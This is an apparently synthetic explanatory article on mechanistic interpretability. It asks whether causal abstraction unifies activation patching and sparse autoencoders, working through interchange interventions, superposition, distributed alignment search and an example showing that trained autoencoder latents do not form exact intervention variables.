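# Whether one framework covers both activation patching and sparse autoencoders

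## What the two methods do, and what it would take for one framework to cover both

Activation patching and sparse autoencoders are two methods of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior. In activation patching, a researcher replaces part of the network's internal state during a run and measures how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that rewrites the internal state as a sum of a few learned pieces, each ideally standing for something a person can name. Many studies now use both methods, and some researchers hold that the two are special cases of a single idea. Judging that claim requires some detail about how each method works and a decision about what counts as a special case.

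### The hidden vector

Both methods start from a language model's hidden vectors. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called the hidden vector. This list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model popular in this research, and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B.

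*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden vector at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added to it. The two main kinds of component are attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and MLP blocks, which transform information at a single position. Because each component's contribution is a separate term in the sum, a researcher can remove or replace one and let the later layers compute as usual from the result. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

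### Patching a single prompt

The sensible next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". This prompt comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes similar sentences. It scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

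A patching experiment on the apple prompt goes as follows. The logit differences are fictitious, and always mean "Mary" minus "John".

1. The researcher runs the model on the prompt, which is the base input. The logit difference is 3.
2. The researcher runs the model on a source input, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", and saves its internal values. "John" is now the better answer, and the logit difference is −2.
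3. The researcher runs the base input again, but overwrites one chosen value, say the output of one attention head at the last token, with the value saved from the source run. Everything downstream of that head recomputes.
4. The researcher reads off the new logit difference. A fall from 3 towards −2 means that the head carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put the measurement in one line. With m for the metric and a for the internal value under test,

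effect of a = m(base run, with a set to its source value) − m(base run).

The reverse experiment ablates every component except one and measures how much of the behaviour the remaining component sustains. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the ablated components take their values from the source run and the logit difference is 1. Ablating every component this way would reproduce the source run, with a score of −2. The scale therefore runs from −2 to 3, and the remaining component keeps (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5, or 60% of the gap. Mueller and colleagues call this ratio faithfulness and use it to score circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task.

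If the researcher had filled in zeros or averages instead, the bottom of the scale would be a different number and would need its own measurement. The choice of replacement value also changes what the experiment shows. Using a value that the network computed on another input, as in the four steps above, is called an interchange intervention. It tests the effect of what differs between the two prompts and holds constant what they share, such as being in English and calling for a name at the end. Ablation with zeros or averages aims to remove a contribution altogether, but zero is an arbitrary number, and later components may rely on the usual average. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy. They replaced contributions with their average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar. Heimersheim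 and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend interchange interventions over ablation in most situations, partly because the patched network tends to stay closer to states it reaches on ordinary inputs.

Some authors use "activation patching" only for interchange interventions, while others, including Mueller and colleagues, also use it for ablation.

What a patch reveals also depends on its direction. In the steps above, the base run favoured "Mary" and the patch could only spoil that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it identifies components that are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies values from the run that favours "Mary" into the run that favours "John", and it identifies components that are sufficient to restore the answer. The two can give different results. If the answer requires two heads at once, spoiling either one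 breaks it, so noising finds both, but restoring only one has no effect because the other still carries the wrong value. If either head is enough by itself, spoiling only one has no effect, but restoring either brings the answer back, so denoising finds both. Real networks contain such arrangements. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the name into place only when the usual heads are disabled. They also introduced path patching, which sends the replacement value only along chosen connections to separate a head's direct effect on the output from effects that pass through other heads.

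Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the other available metrics. It ignores components that raise both names equally, and contributions to it are roughly additive, unlike contributions to probabilities. A known problem is that a patch that simply damages the model pushes both logits towards the same level, so a denoising run that began at −2 moves towards 0, which looks like 40% recovery on the scale above. The 1 in the example cannot come from this kind of damage alone, since it is on Mary's side of zero.

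### Why single neurons are poor units, and what superposition claims

In step 3 the researcher chose an attention head. A finer choice would be a neuron, which is a single entry of a hidden vector. But neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several concepts with no obvious connection, so patching it changes a little of each.

The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. On this hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of hidden vectors, and represents more features than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so when one feature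 is present, a reading along a neighbouring direction picks up a little of it. If most features are absent most of the time, this interference is rare enough that the network benefits from representing the extra features.

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

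In the smallest case, two features share one dimension, one stored as a positive number and the other as a negative number. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, can read off either feature and goes wrong only when both are present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as two features sharing a dimension become rarer, a ReLU reading recovers nearly all of each feature's variance, whereas the best purely linear reading recovers half.

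Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence for it, because they can also occur without superposition. If a network had exactly as many features as dimensions, all perpendicular but rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron would still mix several features. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by feature directions rather than by neurons. With or without superposition, the useful directions probably do not line up with the neurons, so researchers have to find them.

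### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to find them without being told what to look for. It has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden vector h into a longer list of numbers z, the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. The code is long. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues used SAEs with 64 times as many entries in the code as in the hidden vector. Each entry comes with a direction, the matching column of W_dec, and the entry and its direction together make up a latent. Written out, the hidden vector becomes

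h = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + b_dec + ε,

where the v's are the latents' directions and ε is the reconstruction error, whatever part of h the SAE failed to rebuild. On any one token nearly all the z's should be zero.

Training adjusts the weights over a large stock of saved hidden vectors so as to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the code, which pushes most entries to zero. Without it, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy its input without revealing any structure in it. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the count has no useful gradient for training, so the second term uses the sum of absolute values instead. Training could reduce this sum without making the code sparser, by shrinking the z's and lengthening the v's, so researchers typically fix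 each v at length one. The penalty also shrinks entries that should be large. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to reconstruction error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that a higher λ yields sparser codes that are easier to read but lose more information.

This training doesn't label the latents. Researchers add labels afterwards, and when there are tens of thousands of latents, they use another language model to write them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. A language model reads passages on which the latent is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the latent's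 interpretability score. One early-layer latent, which the model described as responding to the letter W and words that begin with it, scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so the predictions were weakly negatively correlated with its actual activity. On average, the SAE's latents scored well above neurons, but the advantage almost disappeared by the final layer.

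### What each method leaves open

The SAE loss contains h, ĥ and z but not the language model's output, and training leaves the language model unchanged. An SAE therefore learns what hidden vectors look like without any information about what later layers do with them. If a direction accounts for a thousandth of a hidden vector's squared length but settles the choice between "Mary" and "John", omitting it barely increases the SAE's loss. A large, regular pattern will get its own latents, perhaps with excellent labels, even if every later layer ignores it. Shi and colleagues argue more generally that a feature can fit a verbal description well without being one that the network uses.

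Activation patching has the opposite gap. It measures effects on the output directly, but the formula for the effect of a requires the researcher to have already chosen a. The options Heimersheim and Nanda list are a whole hidden vector at one position, the output of one head or MLP block, a single neuron, and an SAE latent. Their rule of thumb is to begin with large units and move to smaller ones, which is sound advice about order but doesn't settle which small units to use. Swapping a whole hidden vector moves the name together with everything else that differs between the two prompts, and swapping a polysemantic neuron moves fragments of several features, so a patching result can be accurate even if the unit was not worth isolating.

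The methods also rest on different assumptions. *Position* (2026), which audits causal claims in the interpretability literature, lists three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, the patch does not switch on dormant parallel circuits, and the output metric captures the property of interest. For SAEs, it lists the assumption that the latents recover the model's true features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them. Because the two lists do not overlap, the methods complement each other, but this is also the reason to doubt that they are two forms of the same method.

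### Three tests for "subsumes"

A claim that one framework covers both methods can be modest or ambitious, and evidence for the modest claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the ambitious one. Three tests distinguish the two claims.

If a shared vocabulary is enough, a framework covers both methods when it can describe them in the same terms. This standard is easy to meet. Linear algebra meets it, since both methods operate on vectors, but nobody regards linear algebra as unifying them.

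A framework covers both methods if it contains one formal definition that patching experiments and SAEs both satisfy as researchers actually use them. Reconstruction error is an obvious obstacle. *RAVEL* (2024), an evaluation of methods for separating the attributes that a language model represents, points out that mapping a hidden vector to latents and back is reversible only when the error is zero. A definition that requires an exact two-way map would therefore include an ideal SAE but exclude the ones people have trained.

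One test of a framework is whether it gives researchers predictions or choices that neither method yields alone. They might use it to choose between two equally accurate SAEs whose latents differ, or to predict, before running a patch, how far swapping a given latent will move the logit difference. A framework that supplies a single definition could still fail this test, and adopting it would then change little beyond how people write their papers.

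The main answers in the literature differ over what is basic. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, hold that both methods, along with many others, belong to the theory of causal abstraction, in which interventions on a simple causal model match corresponding interventions on the network. On the feature-decomposition view, the basic step is dividing a hidden vector into features, which an SAE learns to do and every patching experiment assumes has been done. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, adopt the complementary-stages view, in which researchers use SAEs to find candidate variables and activation patching to test them.

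## How causal abstraction describes both methods, and where the description is exact

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to describe activation patching, SAEs, path patching, ablation and several other methods. In a short talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) claims that everything in mechanistic interpretability fits the framework. The description is exact for patching. For SAEs, it is exact only under a condition that no trained SAE meets, and even an SAE that met it could break the framework's rules for what counts as a variable.

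### Causal models, and when one describes another

In this theory, a causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, a function that computes its value from the others. Neural networks and short algorithms are both causal models. In a neural network, the variables are the inputs, neurons and outputs, and the weights supply the mechanisms. An intervention changes a mechanism. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces the mechanism with a constant. The variable then keeps that value whatever happens upstream, and the model recomputes everything downstream.

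Whether an algorithm describes a network then depends on two maps. The first, τ, translates states: it takes the values of all the network's variables and returns values for the algorithm's variables. The second, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

τ(state of the network after I) = state of the algorithm after ω(I).

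In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, also requires each of the algorithm's variables to have its own non-overlapping group of network variables. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that several definitions of equivalence are called causal abstraction, so the strength of a claim that a method "fits" the framework can depend on the definition used.

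Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to illustrate the strict version. Its input is two pairs of shapes, where each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct output is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm uses one intermediate variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and outputs True when the two variables agree. In the network, four neurons in the first hidden layer correspond to the first variable and the other four to the second.

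In the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is False. The source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle) also gives False, because only its second pair matches. Setting the second variable to its source value while running the base input makes both variables True, so the algorithm outputs True. If the description is right, copying the second group of four neurons from the source run into the base run should make the network output True as well, although neither run gave that answer by itself.

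The network passes this test and all the others. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 triples in which each intermediate variable has its own source. The published code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

Few trained networks will match an algorithm this perfectly, so the theory also has a graded relation, called approximate transformation. To use it, a researcher chooses a measure of similarity between the translated state of the network and the state of the algorithm, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, that reduces the similarities to one number. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case where the similarity is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average. The distribution affects what the score measures. If the source is always the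 same as the base, interchange intervention accuracy only measures how often the network and the algorithm normally give the same output, so a high score is no evidence about the network's internals.

### Patching as an intervention on a causal model

In these terms, an interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose constants come from the source run. Geiger distinguishes it from steering, in which researchers add vectors of their own choosing, because the network itself computes the inserted values on some input.

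Many patching experiments involve no algorithm and only measure how much of an input's effect passes through one component. The framework represents this as a model with three variables: input, component and output. On the apple prompt, changing the whole input from base to source moves the logit difference from 3 to −2, a total effect of −5. If patching one head moves it from 3 to 1, the indirect effect through that head is −2, and the rest of the effect takes other routes. The model needs no direct arrow from input to output if, and only if, the indirect effect equals the total effect for every pair of inputs.

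Path patching takes two steps. Suppose a researcher wants to know how head A affects the output through a later head B. She first runs the base input with A set to its source value and the other relevant components frozen at their base values, and records the value B computes. She then runs the base input again, changing only B to the recorded value. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention because the value inserted in the second run comes from a run that already contained an intervention.

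Ablation needs a different three-variable model, with an input, an output and a switch for whether the researcher has ablated the component. The model has no variable for the concept that the ablation is supposed to remove. Geiger and colleagues point out that ablation can therefore help determine whether a network uses a concept, but doesn't characterise how.

All these descriptions are exact because a head, a neuron and a whole hidden vector are already variables, or groups of variables, in the network, so they can be described without a translation step that might introduce errors. Features that share neurons are harder to describe exactly.

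### Features that share neurons

A hard intervention on a neuron replaces its whole mechanism, and so disturbs every feature that shares the neuron. Geiger and colleagues therefore extended the theory to interventionals, which take the old mechanism and return a new one. An interventional can preserve part of what the neuron would have computed. One of their examples sets a single digit of a whole number, even though the number is the causal model's only variable. Setting the tens digit to 7, for instance, turns 352 into 372.

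This freedom needs limits, since almost any change to a network is an interventional. Geiger and colleagues single out sets of operations that follow two rules:

- Interventions on different variables commute. Setting the tens digit and then the units digit gives the same result as the reverse order.
- A later setting of a variable overrides an earlier one. Setting the tens digit to 7 and then to 4 is the same as setting it to 4.

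A set of operations that follows both rules is an intervention algebra, and it behaves exactly like hard interventions on some list of variables. In the digit example, those variables are the digits. Flipping a bit between 0 and 1 doesn't qualify, because flipping it twice restores the original value, while setting a variable to the same value twice has the same effect as setting it once.

In the theory, a bijective translation gives access to such variables by redescribing the model's states in new variables. It pairs every state with a unique combination of new values, and every combination is paired with a state. To intervene on a new variable, a researcher translates the state, sets the variable and translates back. Geiger and colleagues prove that a bijective translation is always an exact transformation. They propose defining features, which they call "modular features", as variables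 that form an intervention algebra and are accessible through a bijective translation.

Rotation is the standard case. Their example is a tiny model that computes whether two bits, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It rotates the pair (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees and stores the result in two neurons. The input (1, 0) produces neuron values of about (0.94, −0.34), and (1, 1) produces about (1.28, 0.60). The output mechanism undoes the rotation, adds the two bits and checks whether the sum is 2.

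Suppose a researcher wants to change x₂ from 0 to 1 by patching, with (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying only the second neuron gives (0.94, 0.60). Undoing the rotation gives about (0.68, 0.88), which sums to 1.56, so the output stays at 0. Copying only the first neuron also fails. If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, copies the second coordinate and rotates back, the neurons hold (1.28, 0.60) and the output is 1, because the model represents x₂ across both neurons rather than in either one alone.

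### Learning the rotation

In a trained network nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher writes down an algorithm and picks one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions k. Training then repeats these steps over many pairs of base and source inputs:

1. Run the algorithm on the base input with the chosen variable set to its source value, and note the output.
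2. Run the network on both inputs. Multiply each hidden vector by Qᵀ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and copy k of the resulting coordinates from source to base.
3. Multiply by Q to return to the neurons' coordinates, and let the later layers finish.
4. Adjust Q by gradient descent so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own subspace, and a leftover subspace holds activity that plays no part in the algorithm. A weakness of the original method is that researchers must find k, the dimension of a subspace, by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns a mask value between 0 and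 1 for each rotated coordinate. The source contributes to each coordinate in proportion to that value.

In DAS, multiplying by Qᵀ and then by Q returns the original vector, so the translation is exact even before training. Only the match between the network and the algorithm is approximate, and interchange intervention accuracy measures it.

### The condition on sparse autoencoders

Geiger and colleagues give an SAE the role that Q plays in DAS. The encoder translates hidden vectors into latents, which are the new variables, and the decoder translates them back. They apply this only to an SAE that reconstructs hidden vectors perfectly. They acknowledge that in practice the loss "is never zero" and conclude that trained SAEs are approximate transformations of the network.

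"Approximate" means something different here from what it means for DAS. DAS finds features that are exact coordinates of the hidden vector, and the open question is whether they play the role that the algorithm assigns to them. An SAE's latents leave out part of the hidden vector before anyone proposes an algorithm. A low reconstruction error is also not the same as a good score under the paper's definition of approximate transformation, because reconstruction error is averaged over ordinary inputs without interventions, while the definition uses an average over interventions.

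After training an SAE, a researcher still has to find which latents correspond to which variable in an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues mention two ways. One is to train a linear classifier to predict the variable from the latents, with a penalty that makes it rely on only a few of them, so the latents are selected by correlation. The other is to learn a mask over the latents and judge each choice by the results of interventions, which makes it a form of patching. On this account, the SAE supplies a coordinate system, and a second method, often patching, has to connect it to an algorithm.

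### One formula for four kinds of patch

A single formula covers patches on hidden vectors, neurons, DAS subspaces and SAE latents. It does not appear in Geiger and colleagues' paper, but it restates their recipe of translating, patching and translating back:

h′ = h_base + W(r(h_source) − r(h_base)).

Here r maps a hidden vector to the values of the chosen features, and W maps a change in those values to a change in the hidden vector. The patch computes the feature values in both runs, applies W to their difference, and adds the result to the base hidden vector.

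| Patch | r reads | W writes | Result h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden vector | h itself | the change as it stands | h_source |
| Neuron i | entry i of h | into entry i | h_base, with entry i from the source |
| DAS subspace | Qₖᵀh, the coordinates along k learned directions | along the same k directions, Qₖ | h_base, with those k coordinates from the source |
| SAE latent j | zⱼ, from the encoder | along vⱼ, from the decoder | h_base + (zⱼ of source − zⱼ of base) vⱼ |

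The first three patches use the same directions for reading and writing, which have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Reading the patched features off h′ returns the source values exactly, and the patch leaves everything perpendicular to those directions unchanged.

An SAE reads with its encoder and writes with its decoder, and training doesn't ensure that the two match. Let wⱼ be latent j's encoder row and vⱼ its decoder direction. If the latent is active before and after the patch, adding δvⱼ to the hidden vector changes its reading by δ(wⱼ·vⱼ). This equals the intended change, δ, only if wⱼ·vⱼ = 1. Any other active latent i changes by δ(wᵢ·vⱼ), so it keeps its value only if wᵢ is perpendicular to vⱼ. For both conditions to hold across all latents, each encoder row would have to be perpendicular to every decoder direction except its own. At most 512 latents can satisfy this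 in a 512-dimensional space, and Marks and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-70M have 64 × 512 = 32,768. The ReLU helps, because a latent far below its threshold stays at zero after a small change to its input. When few latents are active, the encoder may therefore read a patch to one of them almost as intended, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

Reading and writing separately also allows an error that DAS can't have. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE latents, notes that a latent's decoder direction can match a true feature exactly even if the encoder never activates the latent when that feature is present. In the formula, r would then return zero for both inputs, and the patch would do nothing, even though W would have written in the right direction. The audit therefore argues that a geometric match between a latent and a feature supports only a correlational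 claim until someone intervenes on the latent.

### Why zero error is not enough

When a sparse autoencoder has more latents than the activation space has dimensions, the fit remains imperfect even as reconstruction improves, so imperfect training does not fully explain it.

Suppose that hidden vectors have two entries, neither of them negative, and that an SAE has three latents with directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2.

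The encoder returns the non-negative code with the smallest sum among those that rebuild a vector exactly. A single ReLU layer can't compute this code, but the code has the lowest SAE loss of all those with perfect reconstruction. The example is thus an idealised SAE, with zero error on every vector it can receive.

The vector (1, 0) has the code (1, 0, 0). An interchange intervention on latent 2 with the source (0, 1) sets that latent to 1, so the code becomes (1, 1, 0), which decodes to the vector (1, 1). But (1, 1) also equals √2 times d₃, and √2 is less than 1 + 1, so the encoder encodes (1, 1) as (0, 0, √2). Latent 2 is then 0 instead of 1, and latent 1 has also dropped from 1 to 0, although the intervention did not target it.

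Both rules for an intervention algebra fail as a result. Commutativity fails because the same two edits produce different hidden vectors depending on their order. After the edit to latent 2, the code is (0, 0, √2). Setting latent 1 to 1 then makes it (1, 0, √2), which decodes to the hidden vector (2, 1). In the reverse order, setting latent 1 to 1 changes nothing because it is already 1, and setting latent 2 to 1 then gives the hidden vector (1, 1).

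Overriding also fails, because a later setting of a latent doesn't always cancel an earlier one. Setting latent 2 to 0 on the original vector leaves it at (1, 0). If the researcher first sets latent 2 to 1 and then to 0, the second edit does nothing because latent 2 already reads 0, so the vector remains at (1, 1).

Zero error guarantees only one of the two conditions for a bijective translation, which is that encoding a vector and then decoding it returns the vector. The other condition is that decoding a combination of latent values and then encoding the result returns the combination, and (1, 1, 0) does not meet this condition. Both conditions would hold if one restricted the translation to codes that the encoder produces. But the encoder never produces a code in which latents 1 and 2 are both active, so a researcher can't set the two latents independently within this restricted set.

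A better encoder would not solve the problem. Whenever there are more latents than dimensions, some weighted combination of the latents' directions cancels out. In this example, d₁ + d₂ − √2 d₃ = 0, so adding a small multiple of the weights (1, 1, −√2) to a code changes the code but not the decoded vector. An encoder given that vector can return at most one of the two codes. So if each latent can vary independently over a continuous range, any encoder will fail to recover some settings.

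Directions 45 degrees apart in a plane are an extreme case. In hundreds of dimensions, many directions can be nearly perpendicular, so after an edit to one or two latents, the values read back may be close to the values set. They are more likely to differ when an edit changes many latents at once, or latents whose directions lie close together.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, reach a similar case using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the maps between them. They consider three concepts stored as three directions in a plane, where the map from three concept values to a point in the plane no longer has an inverse. They describe the goal of an SAE as finding a second causal model, related to the network by causal abstraction, in which the concepts combine freely. They don't show how to construct one from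 a trained SAE.

### Splicing the autoencoder into the network

A defender of the framework can construct such a model directly, by making the SAE a permanent part of the network. At the chosen layer, the spliced network computes the hidden vector h as usual, then the code z, and then the reconstruction error ε = h − ĥ. The later layers receive

W_dec z + b_dec + ε.

Without edits, this sum equals h, and the spliced network gives the same output as the original on every input. But the latents are now actual variables in the network, each with its own mechanism. Setting a latent replaces its mechanism with a constant, which is a hard intervention, so both rules hold automatically. The encoder runs once, before the edit, and does not re-encode the edited vector. In the three-direction example, setting latents 1 and 2 to 1 in either order gives the code (1, 1, 0) and the vector (1, 1). Setting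 latent 2 to 1 and then to 0 returns (1, 0).

This reply is good as far as the formalism goes. It is also useful in practice, because predictions about the spliced network's outputs hold for the original network. Editing latents in the spliced network gives the later layers the same vector as adding multiples of the decoder directions to h in the original, so the outputs must match.

Claims about which variable had which value don't carry over to the original network as easily. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2) are different states of the spliced network, but both pass (1, 1) to the rest of the network, and the original network has only one state for both. If one explanation of an output says that latents 1 and 2 were active and another says that latent 3 was, they disagree only about the added part. Deleting the added variables and connecting their inputs directly to their outputs gives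 back the original network. The original is therefore an abstraction of the spliced network, whereas an explanation of the original would have to be an abstraction of the original. Strictly speaking, an explanation in terms of latents explains the network with an SAE built into it.

The error term ε is defined as whatever the SAE's reconstruction misses, so adding it back makes the spliced network exact for any SAE, including one with random directions or one whose decoder always returns zero, in which case ε is the whole hidden vector. Exactness of this kind therefore can't distinguish a good SAE from a useless one. The error also has as many entries as the hidden vector, and no labels. If a researcher swaps latents and keeps the base run's ε, any information about "Mary" that the latents didn't capture stays in place and can work against the patch. Marks and colleagues therefore include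 the error as a separate component when they trace circuits. Leaving ε out avoids the problem, but the later layers then receive ĥ instead of h, and the network's output can change before anyone has edited a latent.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, similarly treat the coordinates of a featurizer, such as an SAE, as the variables of a separate causal model, and study how that model relates to a simpler one made of human concepts. This is mathematically legitimate, but it assumes that SAE latents are variables, which is the point in dispute when asking whether SAEs fit the framework.

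### Consistency does not pick out the features

If some future featurizer satisfied every condition exactly, causal abstraction would guarantee that an edit to the new variables and the corresponding edit to the network always led to the same result. It would not guarantee that the new variables were the right ones. Geiger and colleagues want a framework that supports any decomposition into features with separate mechanisms, and they treat the usefulness of a particular decomposition as an empirical hypothesis. Their examples of bijective translations include principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which hidden vectors vary most, but a randomly chosen rotation would also meet the definition.

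Zaghw and colleagues use a small example to show that exactness is a weak requirement. They redescribe two bits, x₁ and x₂, as y₁, which is 1 when the bits differ, and y₂, which equals x₂. No information is lost, but the intervention "set x₁ to 0" becomes "copy the current value of y₂ into y₁", which no longer sets y₁ to a constant. The redescription is still exact because the researcher has translated the intervention along with the state. However, x₁ is no longer stored in any one place, and recovering it takes both y₁ and y₂.

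Constructive abstraction rules this out by requiring separate groups of variables for separate concepts. Zaghw and colleagues prove which redescriptions preserve every constructive abstraction built on a given set of groups. These redescriptions can recode the values within each group in any reversible way and move coordinates to new positions, provided that each concept stays attached to its own coordinates. Any other redescription breaks at least one abstraction. If an SAE spreads one concept over several latents, the result suggests patching the whole group as a unit, because the individual latents within it can change from one description to another.

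They illustrated this with autoencoders that each had two groups of two coordinates and were trained on synthetic data. Of ten autoencoders intended to receive edits from a reference model, four reconstructed their data well enough to use. Edits to whole groups transferred from the reference model to all four, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction alone. The test was easy because the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the process that generated the data, and because they used labelled examples to match groups to concepts. The theorem takes the groups and the exact abstraction as given and does not provide a way to find them.

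A perfect score against a specific algorithm does not settle how the network represents a relation in that algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments in two experiments, one on whether two objects were equal and the other on lexical entailment, a relation between the meanings of two words. A further experiment looked inside the aligned subspaces. The entailment subspace broke down into parts that represented the identities of the words, but the equality subspace did not break down into representations of the objects. So only the equality network had a representation of the relation that was more than a combination of representations of the things related.

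Such results depend partly on the restriction to rotations, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice of restriction open. They argue that rotations should be enough if features are linear directions, but that some features may require non-linear maps, as in small recurrent networks whose "onion" representations no linear method can separate.

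The definition does not require sparsity either. A bijective translation may produce codes in which every entry is active on every input, as a random rotation typically does. Such a rotation meets the framework's condition perfectly, while a trained SAE does not. Researchers still prefer the SAE because of the superposition hypothesis, which causal abstraction does not imply.

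## Other proposed common frameworks

Causal abstraction fits patching more closely than it fits trained SAEs. Some other proposals for a common framework treat measuring effects as basic and use SAEs to supply the features whose effects are measured. Others try to derive both methods from what a hidden vector contains.

### Mediators and the search for them

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the field through causal mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference that separates an input's effect on an outcome by the routes it takes. The central object is the mediator, an internal unit that carries part of the effect. Take a base input x, a source input x′, an output metric m and a mediator Z, whose value on x is Z(x). The standard definitions are

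total effect = m(x′) − m(x)

indirect effect = m(x, with Z set to Z(x′)) − m(x)

direct effect = m(x′, with Z set to Z(x)) − m(x).

An ordinary interchange intervention measures the indirect effect. The survey's equation subtracts in the opposite order, but its diagram does not, so signs need checking when comparing papers. The direct effect is the effect of changing the input while the mediator Z stays at its base value. To measure it, a researcher runs the source input and restores Z to its base value, which is the denoising experiment.

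The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. On the apple prompt, the total effect is −5, from 3 to −2. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", spoiling one in the base run and restoring one in the source run both give 3, so the indirect effect through that head and the direct effect around it are both 0. If the answer requires both heads, the two experiments both give −2, so each effect is −5 and they sum to −10. Mueller and colleagues suggest using the two measures together.

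These definitions assume that the mediator Z has already been chosen. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each one takes 144 patched runs per prompt. Testing every set of heads would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs, or about 2 × 10⁴³, and the space of hidden vectors has infinitely many directions. The survey therefore classifies methods by the kind of mediator they use and by how they search for it.

| Mediator | Usual search | Where the survey finds it most useful |
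|---|---|---|
| Whole layers and blocks | Test each one, or train a classifier | Locating an ability, editing the model |
| Neurons and attention heads | Test each one | Locating a behaviour, sometimes checking a hypothesis |
| Subspaces of several dimensions | DAS and similar supervised training | Checking a hypothesis |
| Single directions, including SAE latents | SAEs or trained classifiers | Explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis |

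In this scheme, an SAE reduces an infinite set of directions to a finite list of latents, and patching then finds the latents with the largest indirect effects. Mueller and colleagues call unsupervised searches such as SAE training "largely correlative" because the causal evidence comes afterwards.

The survey compares mediators on how little of the network they use, how many inputs they cover, how specific they are to one behaviour, and how faithful they are to the original model. These criteria conflict. All the information in the network passes through each layer, so swapping a whole layer has the same result as swapping the input. The indirect effect therefore always equals the total effect, so a whole layer is a faithful mediator but does not help explain the mechanism. An SAE latent is more specific and easier to interpret, but finding it requires weights that the network does not contain.

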